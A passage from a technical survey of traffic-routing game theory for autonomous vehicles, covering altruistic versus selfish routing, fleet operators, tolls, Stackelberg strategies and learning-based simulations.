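In Brown and Marden's network with half the traffic altruistic, suppose one unit of selfish traffic is already using both narrow roads. A planner who controls the other unit can then do no better than send it all down the 3-hour road, because putting y units on each of Braess's original routes would raise the total travel time from 5 to 5 + 2y². If the planner could commit to those routes first, the total would be 4, because the selfish drivers would have no reason to use the link. Coordination alone is therefore not enough here, because the altruists also need to anticipate how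 selfish drivers will react.

### Limits on the harm

The perversity index measures this kind of harm. It is total travel time with some altruistic traffic divided by total travel time if all traffic were selfish, so a value above 1 means that altruism has backfired. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, finds its worst possible value for series-parallel networks, which consist only of roads joined end to end or side by side, without cross-links. If travel times are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, the worst value is

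1 + d · min(α, 1 − α)

The harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic, whatever the degree of the functions. For linear functions the index can then reach 1.5, above the price of anarchy of 4/3. For fourth-power functions it can reach 3, compared with a price of anarchy of 2.15.

These figures depend on an assumption that is easy to miss, namely that AVs may be barred from some of the routes. In the worst case for linear functions, half the vehicles are AVs and there are three parallel roads:

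| Road | Travel time (hours) | Open to | Traffic if AVs are selfish | Traffic if AVs are altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | everyone | none | all AVs |
| B | 2x | everyone | all AVs | all human drivers |
| C | 1 | human drivers only | all human drivers | none |

If the AVs are selfish, every trip takes an hour. If they are altruistic, they count a trip on road B as 2 hours, one for their own travel time and one for the delay they cause others, so they are willing to move to road A. Human drivers then move from road C, which the AVs cannot use, and fill the space on road B. These drivers gain nothing, because their trips still take an hour. The AVs' trips now take 2 hours, which raises the average to 1.5 hours.

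Part of Brown's proof is short. Let T be the time of every trip when all traffic is selfish. On a series-parallel network, by an earlier result of Sekar and co-authors, human drivers as a group never need more time because of the altruists, so they average at most T. An AV's travel time is at most the marginal cost of its route, and Brown shows that this is at most (d + 1)T. Adding the two groups gives

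(1 − α) · T + α · (d + 1)T = (1 + dα) · T

This is the bound for α up to 1/2, and a separate argument covers higher shares. The proof also shows that any harm falls on the people in the AVs, since human drivers as a group do not lose on these networks.

### When everyone may use every route

In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion for the same kind of network. They prove that making more of the traffic altruistic never raises total travel time on a series-parallel network. Their theorem assumes that AVs and human drivers are allowed to use the same routes, and that every route the roads physically allow is open.

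Both requirements are necessary. Without the first, Brown's three-road example applies. Hill and Brown show why the second is needed using two pairs of parallel roads joined at a junction, plus a separate road. A ban on one turn rules out one of the four ways to combine a road before the junction with a road after it. The other three combinations work like the routes in Braess's network with the link. When half the traffic becomes altruistic, total travel time rises from 4 to 5 as before, even though the road map contains no cross-link.

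The theorems therefore do not contradict each other, because they cover different situations:

| Network | Routes open to everyone | Can altruistic AVs raise the total? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads, or groups of them joined end to end | All | No | Brown and Marden; Yi and Wei |
| Series-parallel | All | No | Hill and Brown |
| Series-parallel | Only some | Yes, by a factor of at most 1 + d · min(α, 1 − α) | Brown |
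| With cross-links | All | Yes, in some cases | Brown and Marden |

All of these results assume a single origin and destination. A real city has cross-links, turn bans and many destinations, so none of the guarantees against harm applies to it directly. The worst cases do not describe a real city either, because they depend on travel times tuned to the altruists' calculation.

### Rules that do not depend on the map

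A reward that adds the delay on each road can be computed road by road, without a map of the network, and so can marginal-cost tolls. This makes both attractive for software that has to work in many cities. Brown and Marden ask whether any toll of this kind can help on some networks without doing harm on others. In their model, drivers differ in how much they mind paying, from almost not at all up to some limit, and the authority does not know how much each driver minds. They find that no such toll exists if it has to work on all networks.

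The proof first looks at networks where selfish routing is already optimal, since a harmless toll must leave those alone. Suppose two roads in a row, with travel times t₁ and t₂, run alongside a single road whose travel time is t₁ + t₂. Selfish traffic splits evenly, which is also the best split, so the toll on the single road has to equal the two other tolls combined. More tests of this kind rule out every toll except those of the form

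κ₁ · t(x) + κ₂ · x · t′(x)

where κ₁ and κ₂ are constants. If κ₂ is zero, the toll is proportional to travel time and changes nobody's choice of route. If κ₂ is positive, the toll does harm on some version of the Braess network with a separate road, where half the drivers hardly respond to it.

Drivers who ignore tolls behave like selfish human drivers, and drivers who respond to them behave like AVs whose reward gives others' delay a social weight β, so the example can be restated for AVs. Suppose the wide roads take 1 + β/8 hours and the separate road takes 2 + β. Total travel time is 4 + β/2 with only selfish traffic and 4 + β if half the vehicles are AVs with weight β. Full altruism (β = 1) therefore raises the total by 11%, and a weight of 0.1 raises it by 1.2%. For any positive weight, however small, there is a network on which it increases total travel time, but in this example a small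 weight increases it only slightly.

Parallel roads are again an exception. Brown and Marden prove that scaled marginal-cost tolls never increase total travel time on such roads as long as even the most sensitive driver counts others' delay no more heavily than their own time. For AVs, this means a weight of at most 1. A higher weight can increase total travel time. For example, selfish routing is already optimal on Pigou's roads with half their usual traffic, but if all vehicles had a weight of 2, a third of them would take the long road and total travel time would be 11% higher.

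The impossibility result applies to a rule that must work everywhere without adjustment. An operator who knows the network and the AV share can check for harm in advance, for example with Yi and Wei's condition, and set the weight accordingly.

### How altruistic should an AV be?

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, study traffic in which everyone is partly altruistic. If every vehicle has the same weight β and travel times are linear, the price of anarchy on any network is at most

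4 / (3 + 2β − β²)

If travel time on each road rises linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 for selfish vehicles (β = 0), 1.07 for β = 1/2 and 1 for β = 1, where β is the weight each vehicle gives to the delay it causes others. Half the full weight therefore removes most of the possible waste. The worst case is a version of Pigou's network in which the long road takes 1 + β hours. With β = 1/2, all the vehicles stay on the narrow road and take 60 minutes, while the best split would average 56.25. For travel-time functions of any steepness, the price of anarchy is at most 1/β, provided total travel time on each road is a convex function of its traffic.

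Weights can also differ between vehicles. If a share α of the traffic is fully altruistic and the rest is selfish, Chen and colleagues bound the price of anarchy on parallel roads at 4/(3 + α) for linear travel-time functions and 1/α for very steep ones. With 40% of the traffic altruistic, the second bound means that total travel time is at most 2.5 times the optimum. For general networks, Chen and colleagues cite a result by Bonifaci and co-authors which implies that, without a limit on steepness, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily high for any altruistic share below 100%.

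Chen and colleagues also compare ways of spreading the same average weight. Their bound is lowest when everyone is equally altruistic and highest when some are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. With an average weight of 1/2 and linear functions, the two bounds are 1.07 and 1.14. These bounds describe worst cases, and the order can be reversed on a particular network. On Pigou's original roads, the average trip takes 45 minutes, the optimum, when half the traffic is fully altruistic, and 46.7 minutes when everyone has a weight of 1/2.

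These results assume that each vehicle is a negligible part of the traffic. With a small number of large users, more altruism makes the worst case worse. For linear functions, the highest possible ratio rises from 2.5 when users are selfish to 3 when they are fully altruistic. Chen and colleagues attribute this to altruists accepting more traffic patterns as stable, because a user who might leave a bad route also counts the delay this would cause users of the new one. However, their bound for the best equilibrium improves with altruism, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium the users reach.

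In mixed traffic, the designer of an AV faces a trade-off. A high weight is best if nearly every vehicle is an AV, but it allows the most harm if only half of them are. Hill and Brown, in *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, look for a single weight that a designer could use without knowing the AV share. They consider series-parallel networks where AVs may be barred from some routes, and prove that the perversity index is at most 1 + βdα, a value that some networks reach for α up to 1/2. They then choose the weight at which the worst perversity index with half the traffic automated equals the worst price of anarchy with all of it automated. Solving their equation gives:

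| Degree d | Price of anarchy, all selfish | Worst perversity index, half fully altruistic | Balanced weight β | Worst ratio in both cases at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 1.43 |

An AV designed this way would count a minute of other people's delay as 13 to 17 seconds of its own time. The guarantee is much better than for full altruism or full selfishness, but the calculation treats a total travel time 14% above the optimum as just as bad as one 14% above what selfish drivers would have achieved. A city might well care more about the second, since it means the AVs have made traffic worse. The calculation also checks only two AV shares. Hill and Brown's upper limit on the perversity index keeps rising as the AV share goes from one half to one, and they do not determine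 the index's exact value in that range.

The argument for such a low weight depends entirely on AVs being barred from some routes. If all vehicles can use every route on a series-parallel network, Hill and Brown's later theorem implies that fully altruistic AVs do no harm, and a lower weight on altruism only loses some of the benefit.

### Parallel roads that can jam

*Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) models roads that can jam, whereas in the earlier models travel time rises smoothly with traffic. Up to a maximum flow, all cars travel at normal speed. If more cars crowd onto the road, it jams and fewer get through per minute. AVs keep shorter gaps in this model, which raises the maximum flow.

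Their altruists also follow a different rule. They accept any route that is at most a certain percentage slower than the quickest one, perhaps in return for a cheaper ride, and do not count the delay to others. A planner then decides which of these routes they take.

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate this with three routes out of Beverly Hills in Los Angeles. Without traffic, Coldwater Canyon takes 25 minutes, the 405 freeway 30 and Laurel Canyon 35. Suppose there are too many cars for Coldwater Canyon alone. In the best selfish equilibrium, Coldwater Canyon is so jammed that it also takes 30 minutes, and the remaining cars take the freeway, which flows freely. In worse equilibria, both roads are jammed and take 35 minutes or more.

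If enough AV passengers accept a trip 20% longer than the quickest, a planner can send them on the freeway, which takes 30 minutes, and the other drivers can fit on Coldwater Canyon and get through in 25. The altruists then spend no longer than in the best selfish equilibrium, and everybody on Coldwater Canyon saves 5 minutes. Altruists also lose nothing compared with selfish traffic on Pigou's roads, but there the benefit grows gradually with their number. On Coldwater Canyon, the benefit comes from preventing a jam, which would reduce the number of cars the road carries.

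Because of this effect, Bıyık and colleagues can prove that there is no upper limit to how much altruism may help, even if the altruists accept only a very slightly longer trip. In their traffic simulations, moving from the worst selfish equilibrium to the best one halved the average travel time, and altruistic AVs halved it again, so only the second halving is due to altruism. Both figures assume that traffic settles into the pattern the planner has calculated. Bıyık and colleagues describe how to compute that pattern but do not say how a planner would bring it about, which matters because the same number of selfish drivers can also get stuck in a much worse one.

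## Models in which one operator routes a whole fleet

An operator that assigns routes to many vehicles can send some of them on slower routes so that the others travel faster. Whether this helps the rest of the traffic depends on whose travel time the operator is trying to reduce. A public planner might route its vehicles to reduce everyone's travel time, while a robotaxi company would more likely try to reduce only its own fleet's.

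### A fleet on Pigou's roads

Suppose an operator with the fleet objective runs a share α of the traffic on Pigou's roads. Human drivers all take the narrow road. If the operator puts y units of its traffic there too, the road takes 1 − α + y hours, and the fleet's total time is

y · (1 − α + y) + (α − y) · 1

This is lowest at y = α/2, so the fleet sends half its vehicles each way, whatever its size. The narrow road then carries 1 − α/2, and the total travel time of all traffic is

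(1 − α/2)² + α/2

At α = 0.4 the total is 0.84 hours, compared with 1 for selfish AVs and 0.76 for altruistic ones. At α = 1 the fleet is all the traffic, and the total is the optimal 0.75. The average travel times, in minutes, are:

| Fleet's share | Fleet | Human drivers | Everyone | Everyone, if AVs were altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.5 | 57 | 57.2 | 54.6 |
| 40% | 54 | 48 | 50.4 | 45.6 |
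| 75% | 48.8 | 37.5 | 45.9 | 45 |
| 100% | 45 | – | 45 | 45 |

An example with 1,000 vehicles, 400 of them in the fleet, shows why the operator sends only half its fleet down the long road. With 600 human drivers and 200 fleet vehicles on the narrow road, the trip takes 48 minutes. One more vehicle would slow each of them by 3.6 seconds, which adds up to 36 minutes for the human drivers and 12 for the fleet. Including its own 48-minute trip, that vehicle would add 96 minutes to the total travel time, compared with 60 on the long road. But the operator counts only its own fleet's time, 48 + 12 = 60 minutes, so the two roads are equally good for it.

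A fleet that makes up a share s of the traffic on a road takes into account a share s of the delay its vehicles cause there, so it behaves on that road like a vehicle with social weight β = s. As the fleet grows, it takes more of the delay into account, but only because a larger share of the delay falls on its own vehicles.

### Several operators on the same roads

Game theorists call this kind of model an atomic splittable game, "atomic" because each user is large enough to affect travel times and "splittable" because a user can divide its traffic among routes. In equilibrium, no operator can cut its own total travel time by rerouting its vehicles while everyone else's routes stay fixed. *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) was written with freight companies in mind, but it also mentions route-guidance services that minimise their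 clients' overall travel time.

If K operators of equal size share all the traffic on Pigou's roads, they put K/(K + 1) of it on the narrow road. The average trip takes 45 minutes with one operator, 46.7 with two, 48.8 with three and 55 with ten. As the number of operators grows, the average approaches the 60 minutes of selfish routing.

Cominetti and colleagues prove that this pattern holds on any network with one origin and one destination, as long as the operators are equal in size. Having more operators never lowers total travel time, and the total never exceeds that of selfish traffic. The reason is that K equal operators jointly minimise

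C + (K − 1) · Φ

where C is total travel time and Φ is Beckmann's potential function, the quantity that selfish drivers jointly minimise. With one operator only C remains. With many, Φ dominates.

Operators of different sizes are harder to analyse. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) proves that such operators also never do worse than selfish traffic if the network has one origin and destination and no cross-links. For linear travel-time functions, the proof starts with equal operators and gradually moves traffic from the smaller ones to the larger ones until each has its actual size. Total travel time never rises during this process, so equal sizes are the worst case for a given number of operators on such a network.

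### When merging travellers into a fleet backfires

When there are several origins and destinations, routing vehicles as a fleet can increase total travel time, and even the fleet's own. In an example by Cominetti and colleagues, two groups of travellers, each with 1 unit of traffic, share a road that takes x hours when it carries x units. The first group's only alternative takes 1.9 hours, and the second group's takes 2.8.

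If everyone is selfish, the whole second group uses the shared road, and travellers from the first group join them until that road also takes 1.9 hours. Every trip takes 1.9 hours, for a total of 3.8. If one operator routes the second group instead, it takes the first group's routes as given and tries to relieve the shared road by sending a few of its vehicles the slow way. But travellers from the first group take their place, so the shared road still takes 1.9 hours.

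| Second group | Its traffic on the shared road | Its total time | Total time, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish drivers | 1 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| One fleet | 0.9 | 1.99 | 3.89 |
| System optimum | 1 | 1.00 | 2.90 |

The fleet has lengthened its own trips by almost 5% without helping anyone. Moving the last tenth of its vehicles back to the shared road would not help, because with the first group's routes fixed, that road would take 2 hours and the fleet's total would rise from 1.99 to 2. An operator that anticipated the first group's reaction would know that some of those travellers would then leave the shared road again, but operators in an atomic splittable game treat other travellers' routes as fixed.

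Competition between two fleets can have a similar effect. In another example from the same paper, a fleet with 2 units of traffic can use road 1 or road 2, and a fleet with 3 units can use road 2 or road 3. With x units of traffic on a road, the trip takes x hours on roads 1 and 2 and 2x hours on road 3. Selfish drivers would reach the optimum here, with a total travel time of 10. The two fleets reach about 10.5, because each ignores the delay it causes the other on road 2, and too many vehicles end up there. The smaller fleet cuts its total from 4 to about 3.5, while the larger fleet's rises from 6 to about 7.

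### Bounds for any number of fleets

For linear travel-time functions, such losses have a limit. Cominetti and colleagues prove that total travel time with any mixture of fleets and selfish drivers is at most 3/2 times the optimum. The argument extends the short proof of the 4/3 theorem. Let f be the equilibrium traffic on a road with travel time qf + r, let fₖ be operator k's part of it, and let y and yₖ be the same quantities at the optimum. Because each operator counts the extra delay qfₖ to its own vehicles, the equilibrium condition, summed over operators and roads, becomes

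C(f) ≤ Σ [(qf + r) · y + q · Σₖ fₖ(yₖ − fₖ)]

Each product fₖ(yₖ − fₖ) is at most yₖ²/4, so the inner sum is at most y²/4. Since a square is never negative, fy is at most f²/3 + 3y²/4. Together these give

C(f) ≤ C(y) + C(f)/3

and so C(f) is at most 3/2 of C(y). With exactly K operators and no other traffic, the limit is (3K + 1)/(2K + 2), which is 1 for a single operator, 1.17 for two and 4/3 for five.

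Steeper functions leave a wide gap between the worst examples that Cominetti and colleagues found and the limits they could prove:

| Degree | Worst case, all selfish | Bad example with a fleet | Limit they proved with fleets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.343 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 1.67 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 7.83 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 2.29 | none |

Routing in these examples is only a little worse than selfish routing. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, later characterised the worst case for any given set of travel-time functions. Harks (2010) shows in *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* that the price of anarchy on general networks is unbounded, even with only two fleets, if there is no limit on how steep these functions can be.

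The theorem comparing equilibrium with optimal routing of twice the traffic also fails for fleets. Roughgarden and Tardos had extended it to large operators, but Cominetti and colleagues found an error in the description of equilibrium that the extension relied on. Their counterexample has one fleet and one group of selfish drivers, and it needs extremely steep travel-time functions, with powers of 26 or more. For linear functions, they prove that fleets take no more total time than optimal routing of a third more traffic.

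### Tolls for operators that already count some of the delay

The usual marginal-cost toll overcharges a fleet, because the operator already counts the delay to its own vehicles. The correct toll covers only the delay to vehicles outside the fleet, which is (x − xₖ) · t′(x) if xₖ of the traffic x belongs to the operator.

Two equal operators on Pigou's roads should therefore pay a toll equivalent to 15 minutes on the narrow road, rather than the standard 30. They put two thirds of the traffic on that road with no toll and one third with the standard toll. The average trip takes 46.7 minutes in both cases, so the standard toll wastes as much time as having no toll.

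The correct toll generally differs between operators, and a city might not be able to charge them different prices. For linear functions, Cominetti and colleagues show that a common toll of half the usual amount lowers the worst-case ratio from 3/2 to 4/3. They also credit Swamy (*The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*) and others with proving that tolls producing the optimum always exist and that an authority can compute them efficiently.

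### A planner who moves first

The operator may be a planner who wants to minimise everyone's travel time. Yi and Wei proved that when the planner and human drivers choose routes at the same time, the planner does no better than altruistic vehicles that each choose their own route. In Stackelberg routing, the planner instead commits the controlled vehicles to routes first, and the human drivers then settle into an equilibrium around them. The name comes from economic models in which a leading firm moves before its rivals.

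Roughgarden looks for a good rule for parallel roads and begins with two natural ones that fail. Suppose the planner controls half the traffic. The first rule routes the controlled vehicles as if there were no others. In Pigou's example, this puts them all on the narrow road, and the human drivers follow, so nothing improves. The second rule sends each road half the traffic it would carry under the optimal routing. If the short road takes 1.5x hours when it carries a fraction x of all traffic, and the long one always takes an hour, this rule sends a third of the controlled vehicles down the short road. The human drivers then fill the short road until it also takes an hour. The average trip takes 60 minutes, while sending all the controlled vehicles down the long road would have cut it to 52.5.

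The lesson is to use controlled vehicles where selfish drivers will not go. Roughgarden's strategy, largest latency first, works as follows:

1. Compute the system optimum for all the traffic.
2. Rank the roads by their travel time at that optimum.
3. Fill the slowest road with controlled vehicles up to its optimal traffic, then the next slowest, until no controlled vehicles are left.

Let α be the share of traffic that the operator controls. On parallel roads, this strategy keeps total travel time to at most 4/(3 + α) times the optimum when each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, and to at most 1/α times the optimum for any travel-time functions. No strategy can guarantee a smaller multiple in either case.

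| Controlled share | Limit, linear functions | Limit, any functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 | none |
| 10% | 1.29 | 10 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.07 | 1.33 |

In the main case of the proof for 1/α, human drivers end up on every road, so all roads take the same time L. With total traffic set to 1, total travel time is also L. The optimum carries the same traffic, so its slowest road must take at least L. The planner ran out of vehicles before filling that road, so the optimum puts more than α of the traffic there. The optimal total is therefore at least α · L. If human drivers avoid some roads, Roughgarden sets those roads aside and applies the argument to the rest.

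A planner that controls a large share of the traffic may still be unable to reduce the average travel time. Suppose Pigou's long road always takes an hour and the narrow road takes 2x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. Selfish drivers split evenly and everyone needs an hour, while the optimum puts a quarter of the traffic on the narrow road and averages 52.5 minutes. A planner with half the traffic can send all of it down the long road, but the human drivers will fill the narrow road until it takes an hour. To reduce the average, the planner has to control more vehicles than would take the long road if every driver were selfish.

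Largest latency first is not always the best strategy. Suppose three roads take x, 1 + x and 1 + x hours, where x is the share of traffic on that road, and the operator controls a sixth of the traffic. Largest latency first puts all the controlled vehicles on one of the two slow roads, for a total travel time of 8/9. Dividing them equally between the slow roads reduces the total to 7/8. Finding the best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with linear latency functions, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

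The guarantee of 1/α does not hold on networks with cross-links. Roughgarden's counterexample is Braess's network with the link, where each narrow road takes no time until it carries almost three quarters of the traffic, when it jams and takes about an hour. At the optimum, just under half the traffic takes both narrow roads by way of the link, the rest divides between the two original routes, and the average trip takes about half an hour. If a planner controls half the traffic, all the selfish drivers take both narrow roads by way of the link. Every route uses at least one narrow road, so however the planner routes its half, at least a quarter of all traffic joins the selfish drivers on one of the narrow roads and jams it. The average trip then takes at least 1.25 hours, or 2.5 times the optimum, which exceeds the guaranteed factor of 2.

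Chen and colleagues conclude from *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) that a fixed bound for general networks would need a limit on how steep travel-time functions can be.

All these strategies assume that the planner can calculate the equilibrium in advance. In 2019, Lazar, Bıyık, Sadigh and Pedarsani replaced the calculation with learning in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*. A reinforcement learning program controlled all the AVs while simulated human drivers kept changing routes in response to congestion. The program greatly reduced congestion after accidents and surges in demand. Bıyık and colleagues had left open how a planner could move traffic out of a bad equilibrium, and this was an early answer.

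### Human drivers who learn from day to day

A company's fleet may also have the advantage of reacting faster than people do. Jamróz and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with two routes across a bottleneck. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 500; route B takes 15 minutes and has a capacity of 800. Travel times rise with the square of the traffic. If all drivers were perfectly selfish, about 755 would take A, and every trip would take about 16.4 minutes. The average travel time is lowest, at 14.8 minutes, when about 600 take A.

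In the simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, each human driver has a fixed personal preference between the routes, remembers past trips on each, and occasionally picks one at random. After 200 days, a fleet replaces some of these drivers. Every morning its operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each route and then assigns its own vehicles. The researchers let traffic adjust for another 100 days, then compared travel times with those before the fleet arrived.

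| What the fleet optimises | Small fleet | Large fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Its own total time | Fleet gains, human drivers lose | Both gain, human drivers more |
| Everyone's total time | Fleet loses, human drivers gain | Total reaches the optimum; both gain once the fleet is very large |
| Human drivers' time only | Fleet loses, human drivers gain | Fleet loses heavily, and the total is far from the optimum |
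| Delay to human drivers, as much as possible | Fleet gains, human drivers lose | Traffic can swing between the routes, and everyone can lose |

The first row is the most realistic case. The fleet's vehicles do better than the human drivers until the fleet reaches about 25% of the traffic. Beyond that, the operator sends enough vehicles down B to relieve congestion on A, and the people who still drive themselves benefit most, as on Pigou's roads.

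The harm from small fleets does not contradict the theorem by Bhaskar and colleagues, which covers two parallel routes, because that theorem compares fleets with perfectly selfish drivers. In the simulation, some people stay on B because they prefer it, although A is quicker. By a rough calculation from the model's settings, about 660 human drivers take A and the average travel time is about 15 minutes, which is closer to the optimum than it would be if every driver were perfectly selfish. A small fleet sends all its vehicles down A, which saves a few minutes for each vehicle that would otherwise have taken B but slows everyone else on A.

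Other runs support this explanation. When human drivers had weaker preferences and reliably chose the quicker route, a fleet with the same objective tended to help them. Light traffic made the harm worse, and in very heavy traffic the fleet could gain little. Jamróz and colleagues expect real fleets to find more opportunities than the simulated one, because real networks offer more routes and real people are less consistent. However, the operator in their model predicts human choices perfectly, which no real operator can do. They also acknowledge that navigation technology might keep human drivers better informed.

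In the model, drivers could also switch between driving themselves and joining the fleet. If the fleet offered no extra comfort and drivers compared only travel times, a fleet that minimised its own total travel time ended up with about 20% of the traffic. Human drivers are worse off with a fleet of that size. Fleets that deliberately delayed human drivers generally attracted the most customers, because they made driving oneself less attractive.

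### Fleets that compete for customers

An operator paid by the number of customers might not minimise travel time. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (Jamróz, Kucharski and Watling, 2025) finds that if people differ in how much they like automated driving, an operator that wants the largest market share should vary its routing unpredictably. A follow-up, *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski, 2026), adds a second operator and human drivers who learn.

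In the 2026 model, 200 drivers choose each day between driving themselves and handing the car to one of two operators. The service is free, and the city pays each operator in proportion to its customers. Two identical routes each take 10 minutes when traffic splits evenly, and this even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. The operators therefore cause any loss of time beyond that due to random variation in drivers' choices.

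The randomised strategy makes one route slow and keeps secret which one. Suppose an operator has 150 customers and another 50 people drive themselves, splitting evenly between the two routes because they cannot tell which will be quicker. The operator picks a route at random, sends 105 customers down it and sends 45 down the other. The crowded route takes 13.5 minutes and the quiet one 7.5. People who drive themselves average 10.5 minutes, so someone who dislikes automated driving may still join the fleet to be among the 45. The operator gives the quick route to these reluctant customers and the slow one to people who enjoy being driven so much that they prefer 13.5 minutes in the fleet to 10.5 at the wheel. The average travel time for all 200 people rises from 10 minutes to about 11.4.

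In the simulations, randomising won more customers than steady routing with a single operator. With two operators, the results were mixed, but one that kept to steady routing could not compete with one that randomised. Randomising operators also did better in the long run when they promised travel times they could not deliver. The advantage over steady routing also appeared in a more detailed traffic simulator with 150 vehicles. In most of these tests, the operators knew every driver's attitude to automated driving, which makes it much easier to decide which drivers to send on slower routes.

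Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski propose to change what the city pays for. An operator would receive

(1 − μ) · (market share) + μ · (optimal average time / actual average time)

At μ of about 0.5, steady routing became competitive and randomising was no longer worthwhile. In the example with 150 customers, the second ratio is about 0.88, so at μ = 0.5 randomising would be worthwhile only if it raised the operator's market share by more than 12 percentage points. The payment rule needs only traffic counts and travel times, and the city does not have to inspect the routing software. Jamróz and Kucharski study a related problem, detecting a coordinated fleet from the number of vehicles on each route.

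*Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting* (2025) models a further objective, the profit of ride-hailing companies that run both AVs and human-driven cars. Travellers compare the fare, the wait and the travel time with driving alone, so a company's routing affects how many trips it sells as well as how long they take. Such a company gains from shorter travel times only if they lower its costs or bring in customers, so neither the fleet objective nor the altruistic one describes its incentives exactly.

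## Simulations of vehicles that learn from selfish, group or system-wide rewards

The models so far assume that an AV finds the best route for its objective. A real AV might have to learn that route from experience while other vehicles keep changing theirs. Simulations with learning vehicles test how well this works. Selfish AVs sometimes gain a few per cent while making human drivers worse off, and sometimes fail to learn a good route. In the main test of a purely altruistic reward, the AVs made traffic slower, most likely because they could not learn from that reward.

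### How the simulations work

Much of this work comes from one research group at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, and its studies share a design. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *RouteRL*, describe the software behind most of them. Every driver makes the same trip at the same time each day and chooses one of a few fixed routes before setting off. The traffic simulator SUMO then moves each car through the streets and returns its travel time. A typical experiment has four stages:

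1. All drivers are human. They choose routes by past travel times for a few hundred days, until their choices settle.
2. Some of them switch to AVs, which keep the same origin, destination and departure time.
3. The AVs learn for thousands of simulated days, usually while the remaining human drivers no longer change their habits.
4. The AVs stop learning, and the researchers measure travel times over another 100 days.

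In these simulations, AVs drive exactly as human drivers do, so any change in travel times comes from the choice of routes. Before choosing, an AV usually sees which routes earlier vehicles took that day. The traffic simulator SUMO does not use a travel-time function, because delays arise from cars queueing and giving way at junctions. This models delays more realistically than the theory does, but the theory's guarantees no longer apply directly.

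### Six rewards in one town

Akman and colleagues simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The drivers travel between two origins and two destinations, with three routes for each origin-destination pair. After 1,000 days, AVs replace 377 of the drivers and learn for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers' habits stay fixed. The AVs and human drivers then all learn for another 2,000 days.

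The researchers built six rewards from four travel times: the AV's own and the averages for all AVs, human drivers and everyone. They tested each reward in three runs. The table shows the percentage of travel time saved compared with the all-human town, so a negative number means longer trips.

| Reward | What the AV tries to minimise | AVs | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Own time | 4.57 | −0.70 | 0.96 |
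| Collaborative | Half own time, half AV average | 4.28 | −0.71 | 0.86 |
| Social | Half own time, half everyone's average | 4.21 | −0.66 | 0.87 |
| Competitive | Twice own time, minus human average | 4.59 | −0.75 | 0.93 |
| Altruistic | Everyone's average | −23.06 | 0.27 | −7.06 |
| Malicious | Minus human average | −36.29 | −5.43 | −15.12 |

The first four rows are almost the same, probably because averaging over many vehicles gives each one's delay little weight. The averages cover vehicles that depart within five minutes of the AV, about 200 for a typical departure. If one of those vehicles loses a minute, the average rises by only 0.3 seconds. The social reward gives equal weight to this average and to the AV's own time, so a minute of another vehicle's delay counts as much as 0.3 seconds of the AV's. In the terms used earlier, the reward's social weight β is about 0.005. To reach a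 weight of 1/2, the designers would have had to multiply the average by about 200.

The same dilution affects the collaborative and competitive rewards, so Akman and colleagues in effect tested four nearly selfish rewards. They ran each one three times, so differences of a tenth of a percentage point in total travel time mean little. Their results leave open whether a moderate concern for others makes a difference.

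Selfish AVs may also gain partly because the human drivers they replaced choose routes with some randomness in this model, and so sometimes take a slower one. An AV can save time just by reliably taking the quickest route. On the routes that Akman and colleagues examined most closely, the AVs with the first four rewards crowded onto the most favourable route, and some human drivers moved to the least favourable one. Depending on where in town they were travelling, human drivers lost time, lost none or even saved some.

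### Why the altruistic AVs did so badly

AVs rewarded only for reducing everyone's average travel time lengthened their own trips by 23.06% and shortened human drivers' trips by 0.27%. As a group, they lost almost 40 minutes for every minute that human drivers saved. If they had copied the selfish AVs' routes, they would have done better on their own objective, because total travel time would have been 0.96% lower instead of 7.06% higher.

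The likely cause is the credit assignment problem that comes with a shared score. Suppose a change of route adds a minute to an AV's trip and saves other drivers a total of two minutes. The change saves a minute overall, but it improves the average over 200 vehicles by only 0.3 seconds. The average also moves up and down every day because hundreds of other AVs are trying out routes too.

The AVs also had few chances to find out. At first they chose almost entirely at random, but the probability of a random choice fell by 0.2% a day, so each AV made about 500 random choices over the 3,000 days, or 165 per route. Three quarters of these came in the first 700 days, when the other AVs were often choosing at random too. Each AV also learned only from its last 256 trips. In the earlier example with a thousand AVs on Pigou's roads, an AV with a shared score needed about 1,280 days on each road to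 tell the two apart.

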